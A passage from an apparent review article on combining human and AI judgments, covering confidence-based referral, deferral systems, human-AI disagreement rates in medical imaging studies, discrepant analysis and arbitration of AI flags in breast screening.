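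The AI alone would have made 19% of the recall decisions, which may be hard for patients to accept. Verboom says most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could review the AI's recalls as well as its uncertain cases. She also told AJMC (2025) that the numbers would differ in the United States, where only one radiologist usually reads each examination.

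The German and Dutch results both come from old examinations. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports a prospective study of a related workflow, in which radiologists read only the mammograms that an AI did not rate as low risk, about a third of the total. Cancer detection rose by 15%, and recalls rose by nearly as much. The study is better evidence that such a workflow is practical, although any cancers in the unread mammograms would be found only later.

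### Learning when the clinician does better

In its simplest form, Chow's rule assigns every review the same penalty, but reviewers are more reliable on some cases than on others. If an AI is 70% likely to be right and doctors get only 60% of such cases right, referring those cases increases errors. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases whether the AI or the clinician is the better choice at each level of the AI's score.

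CoDoC learns from the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case, without using images. It estimates how accurate the AI and the clinician are at each score, weighting missed disease and false alarms as the hospital chooses, and refers cases to the clinician at scores where the clinician does better. A diagram in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) shows these scores in the middle of the range, with the AI deciding at both ends. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores so that a few odd cases do not determine the thresholds. With plenty of past cases, it performed almost identically to the simpler threshold search that Leibig and colleagues used, but it did better when there were fewer than 1,000.

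The main test used past examinations of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. CoDoC let the AI decide some cases and sent the rest to ordinary double reading. At one setting, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity was 96.9%, compared with 67.6% and 96.1% when humans read every case. Human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

Another setting raised sensitivity to 71.0% but lowered specificity to 95.1%. Dvijotham and colleagues classify that specificity as non-inferior to double reading, but they allowed a margin of five percentage points. Each one-point fall in specificity means 10 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women, so this setting is better understood as a trade-off between sensitivity and specificity.

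In a second test, the researchers applied CoDoC to five commercial AI systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using records of 23,954 people in Dhaka. Referral to radiologists raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the systems but did not improve on the two strongest. To find out whether a better referral rule could have helped, they allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores for referral and tuned the rule on the test cases themselves. This should overstate what any rule based on the score could achieve, but there was still almost no gain.

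An AI's uncertainty is therefore a reason to refer a case only if the reviewer does better on such cases. The radiologists may still have been right about some patients whom the two strongest systems got wrong, but the scores could not show which ones. The strengths of humans and AI are easier to separate in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, where radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the AI was better at early liver fibrosis. A decision model that divided the cases between them cut the number of radiologist assessments by 74% to 92%.

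### A cheap judge and an expensive one

Language models now do much of the grading of other models' answers, and the same trigger can determine when a cheap grader should pass an item to an expensive one. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested a service called JEV, which returns a verdict and a probability for each possible verdict but no explanation. If the highest probability falls below a threshold, GPT-6 judges the item instead, without seeing JEV's answer. No human takes part, so the study tests the trigger but not human review.

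The researchers used 4,850 items that asked which of two replies was better or whether the evidence supported an answer. JEV escalated items to GPT-6 when its confidence was below 0.9, which happened on 23% of them. The combination was right on 90.2% of all items, compared with 90.0% for GPT-6 alone, and cost a third as much. Spending the same amount on escalating random items gave 89.0%. Nearly all of the difference in accuracy between the two judges was on the items JEV escalated, where GPT-6 was right on 75.0% and JEV on 67.7%. On the items JEV kept, JEV was right on 94.7% and GPT-6 on 94.4%.

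Li and colleagues picked out the 23% result after seeing the answers, but they also ran stricter tests. With a threshold fixed in advance, the combination escalated 31% of 1,610 new pairs of replies and scored 93.4%, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6. In a live trial on 570 pairs from two harder sets, it matched GPT-6's 90.2%, but only by escalating 74% of the pairs.

These results qualify the claim that confidence suits any review budget. The threshold fixed in advance escalated 25% of the pairs from a general benchmark and 65% of those from a benchmark of difficult problems. When its cases become harder, an organisation can either keep the same threshold and use more reviewers or keep the same workload and accept more errors.

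Setting the threshold also requires labelled examples from the kind of work it will be used for. With a different expensive judge, the researchers' procedure chose a threshold of 0.7 from 96 sample pairs, only 32 of them difficult. That threshold worked on the general benchmark but lowered accuracy on the difficult one by 4.8 points. Li and colleagues recommend using about 100 local labels and a rule that allows for sampling error. In their simulations, this cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

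### Predicting which cases will divide doctors

A hospital could train an AI to predict whether doctors would disagree about a case, instead of relying on the AI's confidence in its own diagnosis. The prediction would provide some of the information that an actual disagreement does, but before anyone has read the case. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues trained such a model in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2019), using photographs of the retina, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for diabetic eye disease. On more than 20% of the images, doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a specialist.

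The usual method trains a classifier to predict the share of doctors who will choose each grade, then calculates how spread out those shares are. One measure of spread is the chance that two randomly drawn grades differ:

Disagreement = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*₅²)

Here *p*₁ is the share of doctors who choose grade 1, and so on. The result is 0 if all the doctors choose the same grade and 0.5 if half choose one grade and half another. Raghu and colleagues instead trained a model to predict the disagreement directly from the image.

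The two methods can give different answers because doctors may know things that the image does not show, such as the patient's medical history. For example, two patients might have identical photographs but different histories, which lead every doctor to choose grade 1 for the first patient and grade 3 for the second. A classifier given only the photograph predicts an even split between the two grades, which implies a disagreement of 0.5, even though the doctors agreed about each patient. A model trained on the disagreements themselves correctly predicts zero, because the disagreement was zero for both patients. Raghu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the classifier method overstates disagreement on average and the direct method does not.

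In practice the gain was consistent but modest. The direct model predicted disagreement between doctors with an AUC of 78.1%, compared with 76.6% for the best classifier. The researchers also tested the models on a smaller set of images, each of which three specialists had discussed until they agreed on a grade. The best direct model predicted whether the majority of individual grades would differ from the agreed grade with an AUC of 81.0%, compared with 79.0% for the best classifier. It ranked cases by their distance from the agreed grade about as well as five doctors' individual grades did, while the classifiers did about as well as four doctors' grades.

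A hospital can use such a model to find the cases where a second opinion is most likely to differ from the first. But the model has to be trained on cases that several doctors have graded, and it does not flag cases that doctors find easy but the AI gets wrong.

### Confident errors

A trigger based on the AI's confidence never escalates a confident error, even if it causes a large loss. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) asked three consumer systems 60 questions on Indian contract law and had each system rate its confidence from 1 to 10. They counted the wrong verdicts with a confidence rating of at least 9.

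| | Wrong verdicts | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | Share of all 60 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 15.0% |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 31.7% |

If a law firm had reviewed every answer with a rating below 9, it would have caught three of ChatGPT's seven errors, five of Perplexity's 14 and none of Meta AI's 19. When asked whether a buyer could recover the cost of hiring a replacement without first giving notice, Perplexity invented a seven-day period for fixing the breach, although the statute requires 30 days' written notice.

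The test probably encouraged overconfidence. Its prompt told each system to act as the equivalent of a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict, and John and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the ratings. The systems also wrote the ratings themselves when asked, and such numbers may not match the probabilities that a model computes internally. ChatGPT had the highest average rating, 9.4, and the fewest errors, so a rating of 9 meant different things in different systems.

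Li and colleagues found that a smaller share of JEV's errors were confident than of GPT-6's. On two benchmarks, 21% and 12% of JEV's errors had a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 41% and 25% of GPT-6's. But confidence was much less useful on some tasks. Among the pairs of replies that JEV judged with high confidence, it was wrong on 7.9% when the worse reply had the more elaborate style, compared with 1.5% when the better reply did. When JEV checked general responses for false statements without any reference text, its average confidence was 0.91 and its accuracy was 53.5%. It was no less confident in its errors than in its correct answers, so no confidence threshold could have separated them.

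One remedy is to recalibrate the scores. A common method, *temperature scaling*, divides the model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities, with the number chosen to fit a set of labelled cases. Li and colleagues tried it on three tasks. It improved JEV's probabilities on one and made them worse on the other two, perhaps because the fitting sets were small. Even when it works, temperature scaling cannot change how yes-or-no cases rank by confidence. It can correct a misplaced threshold, but a clinic that reviews the 15% of cases where the model is least confident will review the same cases as before.

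Another remedy is to run the AI several times and measure how much its answers vary. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* describes doing this in medical imaging by using several models on the same image or by giving one model slightly altered copies of it. Unlike temperature scaling, this adds new information and can change which cases go to review. Li and colleagues averaged each AI judge's probabilities over both orders in which the two replies could be shown. The chance that a randomly chosen error had lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct answer rose from 69% to 83% for Qwen3.5, an open model, and from 82% to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

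For JEV, averaging raised accuracy by about 0.8 points but did not make confidence better at separating errors from correct answers. JEV rarely changed a confident answer when the order changed, and it gave the same verdict every time in 96 exact repeats. Repeated runs can expose only errors that depend on chance or presentation. The legal systems did worst on ten questions about recent changes in the law, including a 2018 amendment. John and colleagues suspect that the much larger body of older judgments outweighed the new rules, though they could not test this. If they are right, asking the same system again would usually produce the same outdated answer with the same confidence, and someone would need a lawyer or the current statute to find the error.

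## How much more error disputed cases contain

Measuring the extra error in disputed cases takes two error rates, one for cases on which the human and the AI disagree and one for cases on which they agree. Few papers report both. If a task has only two possible answers, though, both rates follow from three totals that papers often do report: the human's errors, the AI's errors and the disputes. Each dispute contains one wrong answer and each agreed error contains two, so:

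Agreed errors = (human errors + AI errors − disputes) ÷ 2

The remaining errors of both the human and the AI must have occurred in disputes, whether or not their errors are independent. The party that makes fewer errors overall is therefore right in more of the disputes.

### Three studies that allow the comparison

In *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared an AI with radiologists at judging how deeply rectal tumours had grown. Both had to distinguish T1 and T2 tumours, which remain within the muscle of the bowel wall, from T3 tumours, which have grown through it and often need treatment before surgery. All 46 test patients had surgery, so a pathologist's examination of the tumour could establish the correct answer in every case, including those on which radiologist and AI agreed.

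The radiologists made eight errors and the AI nine, and they disagreed on 11 patients. The formula gives three agreed errors, so the radiologists were wrong in five disputes and the AI in six. The paper reports that 33 of the 35 agreed answers were right, but its other totals imply 32. Either way, the radiologists were wrong in 45% of disputed cases and in less than 10% of agreed ones. With only 11 disputes, the true rate in disputed cases could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 77%.

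In nine of the 11 disputes, the radiologist had chosen the more advanced stage. The totals imply that the radiologist was right in four or five of those nine. A doctor could therefore predict that the radiologist would usually have chosen the more advanced stage in a dispute, but not whether that choice was correct. Tsai and colleagues suggest sending disputed patients for an MRI scan.

Parpaleix, Parsy and colleagues (2023) did a much larger study, *Assessment of a combined musculoskeletal and chest deep learning-based detection solution*, using the X-rays of 1,772 patients from routine work in a French emergency department. Emergency physicians had read the X-rays first and radiologists had reported on them later, all without AI. The researchers then ran an AI made by Milvue, a company that one of them co-founded. The physicians were wrong about 172 patients, the AI about 211, and both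 about 17. The physicians and the AI therefore disagreed about 349 patients, and the physicians were wrong about 155 of these and the AI about 194. When they agreed, both were wrong in only 1.2% of cases.

The 1.2% is probably too low. The study used the radiologist's report as its reference standard, and a senior radiologist checked that report only when it conflicted with the physician's reading. If the physician and radiologist both missed a fracture, the study counted both as right. If the AI missed it too, the study failed to count an error that the physician and AI shared. If the AI found it, the study recorded a false alarm by the AI.

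In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 17 radiologists to read 500 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. Each radiologist read the full set without AI and then, after a month's break, with the AI's risk scores and heatmaps on screen. The published counts of disputed readings fit only the second session. The AI read one set of images, so its miss rate should be the same whether it is compared with consultants, senior residents or junior residents. Combined with the radiologists' sensitivity in the second session, the counts imply that the AI missed 20.4% of cancers in all three comparisons. Combined with the first session's figures, they would imply miss rates of 22%, 29% and 25%.

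The table brings the three studies together. Most of its figures come from the arithmetic above and do not appear in the papers.

| | Cases in dispute | Human wrong, all cases | Human wrong, disputed cases | AI wrong, disputed cases | Both wrong, agreed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectal cancer staging | 24% | 17% | 45% | 55% | 9% |
| Emergency X-rays | 20% | 10% | 44% | 56% | 1% |
| Mammograms, consultants | 16% | 16% | 55% | 45% | 9% |
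| Mammograms, senior residents | 19% | 20% | 63% | 37% | 10% |
| Mammograms, junior residents | 19% | 21% | 67% | 33% | 11% |

Human error was about four times as common in disputed cases as in agreed ones in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, about five times as common in rectal staging, about six times in the mammograms and 37 times in the emergency X-rays. The ratio varies so much mainly because the error rate in agreed cases varies, and that rate is harder to measure than the rate in disputed cases.

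In Singapore, the AI was right in 174 of 319 disputes with consultants (55%), 238 of 380 with senior residents (63%) and 560 of 838 with junior residents (67%). This order follows from overall accuracy, since the AI erred on 15% of the mammograms and each group of radiologists erred more often.

### Disputes that the human usually wins

The pattern reverses when the AI works on unfamiliar cases. Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, tested a later version of the Milvue system on 336 X-ray images from 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta (brittle bone disease). Repeated fractures and healing make these children's bones look unusual, and the company had not trained the system specifically for them. Seven radiologists with a special interest in children's imaging marked every fracture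 they saw, at first without the AI.

In 86 cases, at least five of the seven radiologists contradicted the AI, and they were right in 76. The AI had missed a fracture in 52 of these and raised a false alarm in 24. The AI was right in the other ten cases. In seven of them there was no fracture, and in three the AI had found a fracture that most of the radiologists missed.

Five specialists who agree are more reliable than one, so a hospital should not expect a single radiologist to be right in 88% of disputes with this AI. Across 107 complete examinations, the average radiologist made about 18 errors and the AI made 27, so an individual radiologist would have been right in only about nine more disputes than the AI. The reference standard may also have favoured the radiologists, because it was the consensus of two other children's radiologists, who may share their habits of interpretation.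 However, those two also knew why each child had come in and could look at earlier images.

Reviewing disputes can be worthwhile even when humans are right in most of them. The majority was wrong in ten disputes, and asking several more radiologists would probably not have corrected those errors.

### Evidence that the cases themselves are hard

None of these studies compared a third reader's accuracy on disputed and agreed cases, which is the test for difficulty described earlier. The nearest thing to that test is in *Strengthening deep-learning models for intracranial hemorrhage detection* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2023), where six experienced neurologists judged whether each of 161 brain scans showed bleeding. The researchers chose 91 of the scans because their AI's answer had been wrong or close to the borderline, and the other 70 because three earlier human annotators had not all agreed.

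The neurologists scored between 64% and 76%, and the AI scored 44%. The AI's low score partly reflects how the researchers picked the scans. The neurologists' scores seem to show that cases hard for an AI or for some humans are also hard for other experts, but the labels were also in doubt. After discussing the scans, the neurologists voted to change 48 of the 161 labels. An expert who matched every revised label would have scored only 70% against the original ones.

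All six neurologists gave the same answer on only 81 of the scans, which is better evidence of difficulty because it does not depend on the labels. But annotators had already disagreed on 70 of the scans, the reported scores combine those scans with the rest, and the neurologists did not read a set of ordinary scans for comparison. The study supports the idea of shared difficulty but does not show how much of it a human-AI disagreement would reveal.

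The AI's score rose from 71 to 79 scans under the revised labels. Each changed label reversed whether the AI's answer counted as correct, so 28 apparent errors became correct answers and 20 apparently correct answers became errors.

The totals for the emergency X-rays imply that the AI missed 18% of the injuries and other findings that physicians had missed, but only 6% of those they had found. Findings that were hard for one therefore tended to be hard for the other, although the 18% represents just seven patients. False alarms did not follow this pattern. Among patients with nothing wrong, the AI flagged 8% of those whom physicians had also flagged and 15% of those whom physicians had cleared. Some of that 15% may have had real findings that both the physician and the radiologist overlooked.

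### What happens when the condition is rare

When a radiologist and an AI disagree in screening, it is usually possible to predict which one is wrong. Suppose 0.7% of screened women have cancer. The radiologist and the AI both have a sensitivity of 75%, but the radiologist has a specificity of 97% and the AI only 90%. If their errors are independent, 100,000 women divide as follows.

| | Women with cancer | Healthy women | Chance of cancer |
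|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 394 | 298 | 57% |
| Only the radiologist flags | 131 | 2,681 | 4.7% |
| Only the AI flags | 131 | 9,632 | 1.3% |
| Neither flags | 44 | 86,689 | 0.05% |

The AI and the radiologist disagree about 12,575 women, and in 98% of those cases the one that flagged the woman is wrong. The AI raises more false alarms, so it is wrong in 78% of the disagreements. The radiologist is wrong in the other 22%, compared with 0.4% of cases where the two agree.

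Those percentages combine false alarms with missed cancers, which matter more. Of the radiologist's 2,812 errors in disputed cases, 2,681 are false alarms and only 131 are missed cancers. All 131 are among the women whom only the AI flagged, a group in which the radiologist is right 98.7% of the time. A reviewer would have to look at about 74 of these women to find one missed cancer, compared with almost 2,000 of the women whom both cleared. The women whom only the AI flagged are therefore a good group to search for missed cancers, even though nearly all of those flags are false.

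The Singapore data suggest which of these figures depend on the assumption of independence. Of the readings in which the AI flagged a mammogram and the consultant cleared it, 67% involved cancer, a high figure because half of the mammograms showed cancer. Reweighting the readings to a cancer rate of 0.7% lowers it to 1.4%, close to the calculated 1.3%. After the same reweighting, the chance of cancer is 2.7% when only the consultant flags a mammogram and 26% when both do. The 26% is less than half the calculated figure because the consultants and the AI raised false alarms about some of the same women. The Norwegian figure for two radiologists was even lower, about 16%.

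Reweighting cannot correct for changes in how people read. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes radiologists rereading 758 screening examinations in a study where half the women had cancer. Radiologists had flagged 34% of these examinations in the original screening, and flagged 59% in the study when working without AI. Sensitivity rose from 64% to 84%, but specificity fell from 96% to 67%, as the number of healthy women flagged rose from 17 to 126.

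An AI read the same images and wrongly flagged 15 healthy women. It therefore disagreed with the original radiologists about at most 32 of the 379 healthy women but with the study radiologists about at least 111, although its answers were the same in both comparisons. A programme that estimated its number of disputes from the study would expect far too many, and would expect the humans to raise most of the false alarms.

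Which party is usually wrong in a disagreement also depends on local flagging habits. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, radiologists flagged 22.5% of examinations and the AI flagged 7.1%, with similar sensitivity. Cancer was present in 0.5% of the examinations the radiologists flagged and 1.5% of those the AI flagged. If the errors were independent, the chance of cancer would be about 0.6% when only the AI flagged a woman and 0.2% when only the radiologist did. This reverses the order in the calculation above because here the radiologists over-called.

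A finding flagged by only the physician or only the AI can be unreliable even when the condition is common. About 35% of the emergency patients had a fracture or another finding, yet the flag was wrong in 80% of disputes. Physicians and AI both caught most of the real findings, so those cases rarely led to a dispute.

### Checking only the disputed cases

Establishing the truth takes a lot of work, so researchers are often tempted to do it only where the two answers differ. Statisticians call this *discrepant analysis* or discrepant resolution. It began in the evaluation of laboratory tests. Researchers compared a new test with an established but imperfect one, used a third test to settle disagreements, and treated every agreed result as correct.

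Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, invent an example with 3,000 specimens. A perfect but costly third test would show the following.

| | Specimens | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 1,800 | 95% |
| Only the new test positive | 600 | 40% |
| Only the established test positive | 200 | 15% |
| Both tests negative | 400 | 15% |

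The new test misses 90 diseased specimens, 30 of them in the disputed group and 60 in the group that both tests called negative. A researcher who checks only the disputed specimens finds the 30 but not the other 60, and also counts all 1,800 agreed positives as diseased, though 90 of them are not. The researcher therefore estimates the new test's sensitivity at 98.6% and its specificity at 61%, when the true values are 95.6% and 53%.

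Settling the disputes always raises the new test's apparent accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues point out that this does not always make the estimate worse, because errors in the established test may have made the new one look less accurate than it was. But researchers can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect standard, notes that experts typically advise against discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased.

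The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells companies not to report sensitivity or specificity calculated in this way. The agency accepts in its statistical guidance on diagnostic tests that resolving disputes with a sound reference standard can show which of two tests is right more often. This agrees with the formula at the start of this section, where the disputes determine the difference between the two parties' error counts but not either count itself. Finding each party's accuracy also requires checking at least some of the agreed cases.

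A random sample of them may be enough. In the invented example, Hawkins and colleagues apply the perfect test to 200 specimens from each of the four groups, 800 in all, and weight the results by group size. They would need about 1,450 perfect tests to estimate the new test's sensitivity just as precisely from a simple random sample.

Sampling is harder in screening. In the 100,000-woman calculation, a random sample of 10,000 women whom both readers had cleared would contain only about five cancers, and nobody would biopsy 10,000 apparently healthy women to find them. Screening studies therefore depend on long follow-up of everyone screened.

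### How study design can create or remove disputes

*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) reported the most extreme figures. It compared an AI's output with the radiologists' reports for 650 lung scans at Massachusetts General Hospital and found at least one discrepancy in 546 of them, or 84%. A senior chest radiologist then reviewed the discrepancies and upheld all but two of the original reports. On the face of it, the radiologists were wrong in 0.4% of disputes.

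Much of this disagreement came from the definition of a discrepancy, which included any difference between the two accounts in the number, size, type or location of nodules. In 206 scans, the differences concerned only nodules or features too minor to affect the patient's care. In another 160, they concerned the size, density type or location of a nodule that mattered. That leaves 180 scans, or 28%, with a dispute about whether an important nodule was there. Even this count may be too high. Two published examples of an important nodule that the AI missed measured 4 mm and 2 mm, but the study's definition gives 6 mm as the usual minimum for a solid nodule to count as important.

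The reviewer, who was one of the researchers, could see both the AI's output and the colleague's report. This made it easy to defer to the colleague, and there was no biopsy or follow-up to check the decision against. The FDA warns that resolving disagreements with a method that is not a reference standard can provide little or no usable information about accuracy. The reviewer did not assess the 104 scans without a discrepancy, so the study provides no error rate for agreed cases.

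The radiologists had also written their reports with the AI's output available. If the AI flagged a nodule that a radiologist had overlooked, the radiologist could add it to the report, leaving no discrepancy to count. The remaining discrepancies were more likely to be cases where the radiologist had already considered and rejected the AI's answer. The 0.4% is therefore weak evidence of how often a radiologist working independently would be wrong when the AI disagreed. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues acknowledge that access to the AI may have reduced the number of discrepancies.

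The Singapore figures allow an estimate of the size of this effect. With the AI on screen, senior residents were wrong in 96 more disputes than the AI was. Their unaided error rate implies that this gap would have been about 180 without the AI's help. For consultants it would have been about 60 instead of 29, and for junior residents about 425 instead of 282. The AI's help evidently removed many disputes in which the radiologists would have been wrong, although some of the improvement may have come from reading the same mammograms a second time. The human error rates for disputed mammograms in the earlier table are therefore probably lower than independent readings would have given.

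A referee who does not know the two answers can reach very different results. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, compared human and AI grades for 1,000 proofs of olympiad problems. Three inexpensive language models graded each proof, and it passed only if all three passed it. The AI and human grades differed on 121 proofs. Grayzel then had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, regrade 40 of these without seeing the earlier grades. Its grade matched the human's on 22 and the AI judges' on 18.

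Proofs that only the AI judges had passed were overrepresented among the sampled disputes. Adjusting for this lowers the human's share of wins from 55% to about 52%, which a sample of 40 is too small to distinguish from an even split. GPT-5.5 may also share the other models' weaknesses, and its explanations often depended on a judgment call, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Nobody regraded the 879 proofs on which the human and the AI judges had agreed.

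Some of the disputes arose from the grading scale. The human could give any mark from 0 to 7, and a proof needed at least 6 to pass. The AI judges were told to give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a proof that merited a 4 or 5 had to get either a clear fail or a pass. In 32 of the 45 disputes in which the judges passed a proof and the human failed it, the human had given a 4 or 5. In these cases the judges and the human may have held nearly the same opinion of the proof. GPT-5.5 used the restricted scale too, so its verdicts don't show whether a dispute came from a real difference of opinion or from the scale.

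Medical studies have to make similar choices about what counts as an answer. In the children with brittle bones, the AI missed 9 of the 65 examinations that contained a fracture, but 80 of the 206 individual fractures. Comparing whole examinations would therefore reveal far fewer disputes than comparing the marks on each bone. A box drawn by the AI or a radiologist also had to overlap the reference box by at least 40% to count as finding a fracture, so two people could notice the same break and receive different scores.

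Parpaleix and colleagues counted doubtful AI results, which made up 11.7% of the emergency cases, as positive. Whenever the physician had cleared one of these patients, the study recorded a disagreement, even though the AI had only marked the case as doubtful. The study could also miss disagreements, because it reduced each patient's findings to a single positive or negative result. If a physician found a broken hip and the AI detected fluid around the lungs, the two counted as agreeing.

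## Whether senior reviewers settle disagreements correctly

If a radiologist misses a cancer and an AI flags it, the woman benefits only if the reviewers side with the AI. Two papers on the same Google system show how much depends on that review. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the system on mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. They calculated that replacing the second reader with the AI would increase the number of cancers flagged before arbitration by 18% to 20%. Warren and colleagues had people arbitrate the cases at two London centres. After arbitration, the detection rate was 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 7.6 with two human readers, a difference well within the margin of error.

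### Arbitration in London

Warren and colleagues started with 50,000 women and excluded about 9%, mostly because the AI could not process their images. They followed the rest for 39 months. The 22 arbitrators averaged 13.5 years' experience, but only one had used AI before. They trained on 100 practice cases that showed both the AI's answer and the correct answer.

The arbitrators worked in pairs and made 8,732 decisions. For each decision, they looked at the woman's current mammograms and any from her previous screening, then saw the first reader's notes and the AI's output at the same time. The AI drew boxes around suspicious areas but gave no scores.

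The table shows the share of cancers flagged and the share of healthy women cleared, before and after arbitration. Before arbitration, a case counts as flagged if either reader flagged it.

| | Number of women | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by the original screening | 352 | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 136 | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
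| Cancers found at the next round | 235 | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |
| Healthy women cleared | 44,879 | 91.3% → 96.5% | 88.2% → 96.8% |

Overall, the AI could replace the second reader without measurable harm, but most of the hoped-for benefit of finding cancers earlier was lost in arbitration. Based on the percentages, the human and the AI together flagged 124 of the 371 cancers that the original screening had not found, while two humans flagged 51. After arbitration, the figures were 31 and 21, so the lead fell from 73 cancers to 10.

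The AI flagged 3,124 healthy women, and the arbitrators correctly overruled it on 2,307 of them (74%). But they overruled it at almost the same rate on cancers that the original screening had not found, dismissing 80 of about 105 correct flags (76%). When the original screening had found the cancer, they dismissed only about 4% of the AI's flags.

Distrust of the AI can't fully explain this, because human flags followed the same pattern. When both readers were human, arbitrators dismissed 59% of the flags on cancers that surfaced later and 60% of the flags on healthy women. They could not tell these cancers from healthy cases, whether the AI or a human had raised the flag. This is partly a selection effect, since the group consists of cancers that earlier human readers had missed. The study also counted a recall as a detection, although further tests up to three years before a cancer surfaced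 might not have found it.

Arbitrators seem more willing to uphold flags raised by radiologists than flags raised by AI. Among women whose examinations went to arbitration, Danish arbitrators recalled 91% of those with cancer but cleared only 53% of those without it, according to *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*. The London arbitrators upheld roughly 79% of the AI's flags on women with cancer and dismissed 74% of its flags on healthy women. The two studies followed women differently, so only the broad contrast between them is informative.

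### The 93 dismissed cancers

The London arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. In 48 of these women, the AI had correctly marked at least one tumour. It had marked only the cancer in 24, the cancer and other areas in 20, and one of several cancers in four. In most of the other 45, it had marked only the wrong place.

The arbitrators' clearest mistakes were dismissing 13 cancers that the original screening had caught. These are the clearest because other readers had seen enough in the same images to recall the women. Arbitrators dismissed about 7% of the cancers caught by the original screening whether the second reader was a human or the AI, which suggests that experienced reviewers are somewhat inconsistent with one another.

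Extra boxes may also have distracted the arbitrators, but the average number of false boxes doesn't show that they caused the dismissals. The AI drew an average of 1.27 false boxes per woman among the 93, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer and 0.12 among healthy women. However, every woman in whom the AI marked only the wrong place has at least one false box by definition, which raises the average among the 93.

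Earlier images played a part in about half of the 93 mistaken decisions. Mammograms from the previous screening were available for 75% of these women, compared with 51% of all women whose cases went to arbitration after a human-AI reading. When earlier images were available, arbitrators reported that the images had changed the decision in 65.7% of these mistaken cases, according to the paper's results section, or 71%, according to its discussion. This was only slightly higher than the 60% reported for all arbitrated human-AI cases with earlier images.

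Relying on the earlier images is usually sensible, because a spot that looks the same as it did three years ago is probably harmless, and the AI had not seen those images. In these women, however, either the spot was not harmless or the AI had marked a harmless old feature while a cancer was developing elsewhere.

### A second chance for AI flags in Scotland

In the live-screening part of the Scottish evaluation by de Vries and colleagues, two or three senior readers looked again at each woman whom the AI had flagged but routine reading had not recalled. They could see the AI's marks on screen and were told to recall women with subtle changes as well as those with plainly suspicious findings. They reviewed 1,345 women, recalled 55 and found 11 cancers. Seven of the cancers were invasive, and three of the other four were high-grade.

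| Length of review | Women | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 (0.8%) | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 (5.3%) | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 (16.7%) | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 (31.3%) | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 (50.0%) | 0 |

Most of these reviews were quicker than an ordinary arbitration at the centre, which takes one to two minutes. Reviewers naturally spend longer on images that worry them, so the speed doesn't show that the panel was careless. For 54% of the women it dismissed, the panel's reason was that nothing notable had changed since the previous mammogram. In another 30% the marked area looked benign, and in 7% it contained calcified blood vessels. The panel reported seeing no lesion in only 2.4%. Reviewers therefore usually saw what the AI had marked and had a reason to consider it harmless, though only follow-up can show how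 often they were wrong.

Four of the 11 cancers had already gone to arbitration during routine reading and had not been recalled. The panel reversed those decisions after seeing the AI's marks. This is good evidence that a flag can help detect a cancer that reviewers have already dismissed, although senior readers might have found some of the four on a second look without the AI.

De Vries and colleagues then simulated workflows that handle a mammogram differently depending on whether a human or the AI flagged it. Their main version starts with the cautious trigger described earlier, in which a second human reads every mammogram that the first reader or the AI flags, and adds the senior panel. If the usual procedure ends without a recall but the AI's score exceeds a second, stricter threshold, the panel reviews the case with the AI's marks.

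A woman whom only the AI flags can get two further human reviews, the second with the AI's marks on screen. If only a human flags her, the decision at ordinary arbitration is final. In the simulation, this process found 10.4% more cancers than routine double reading, with 0.8% fewer recalls and up to 31% fewer human readings. The 31% reduction assumes that one person does the extra review. With panels of two or three, as in the live evaluation, it falls to 25% or 19%.

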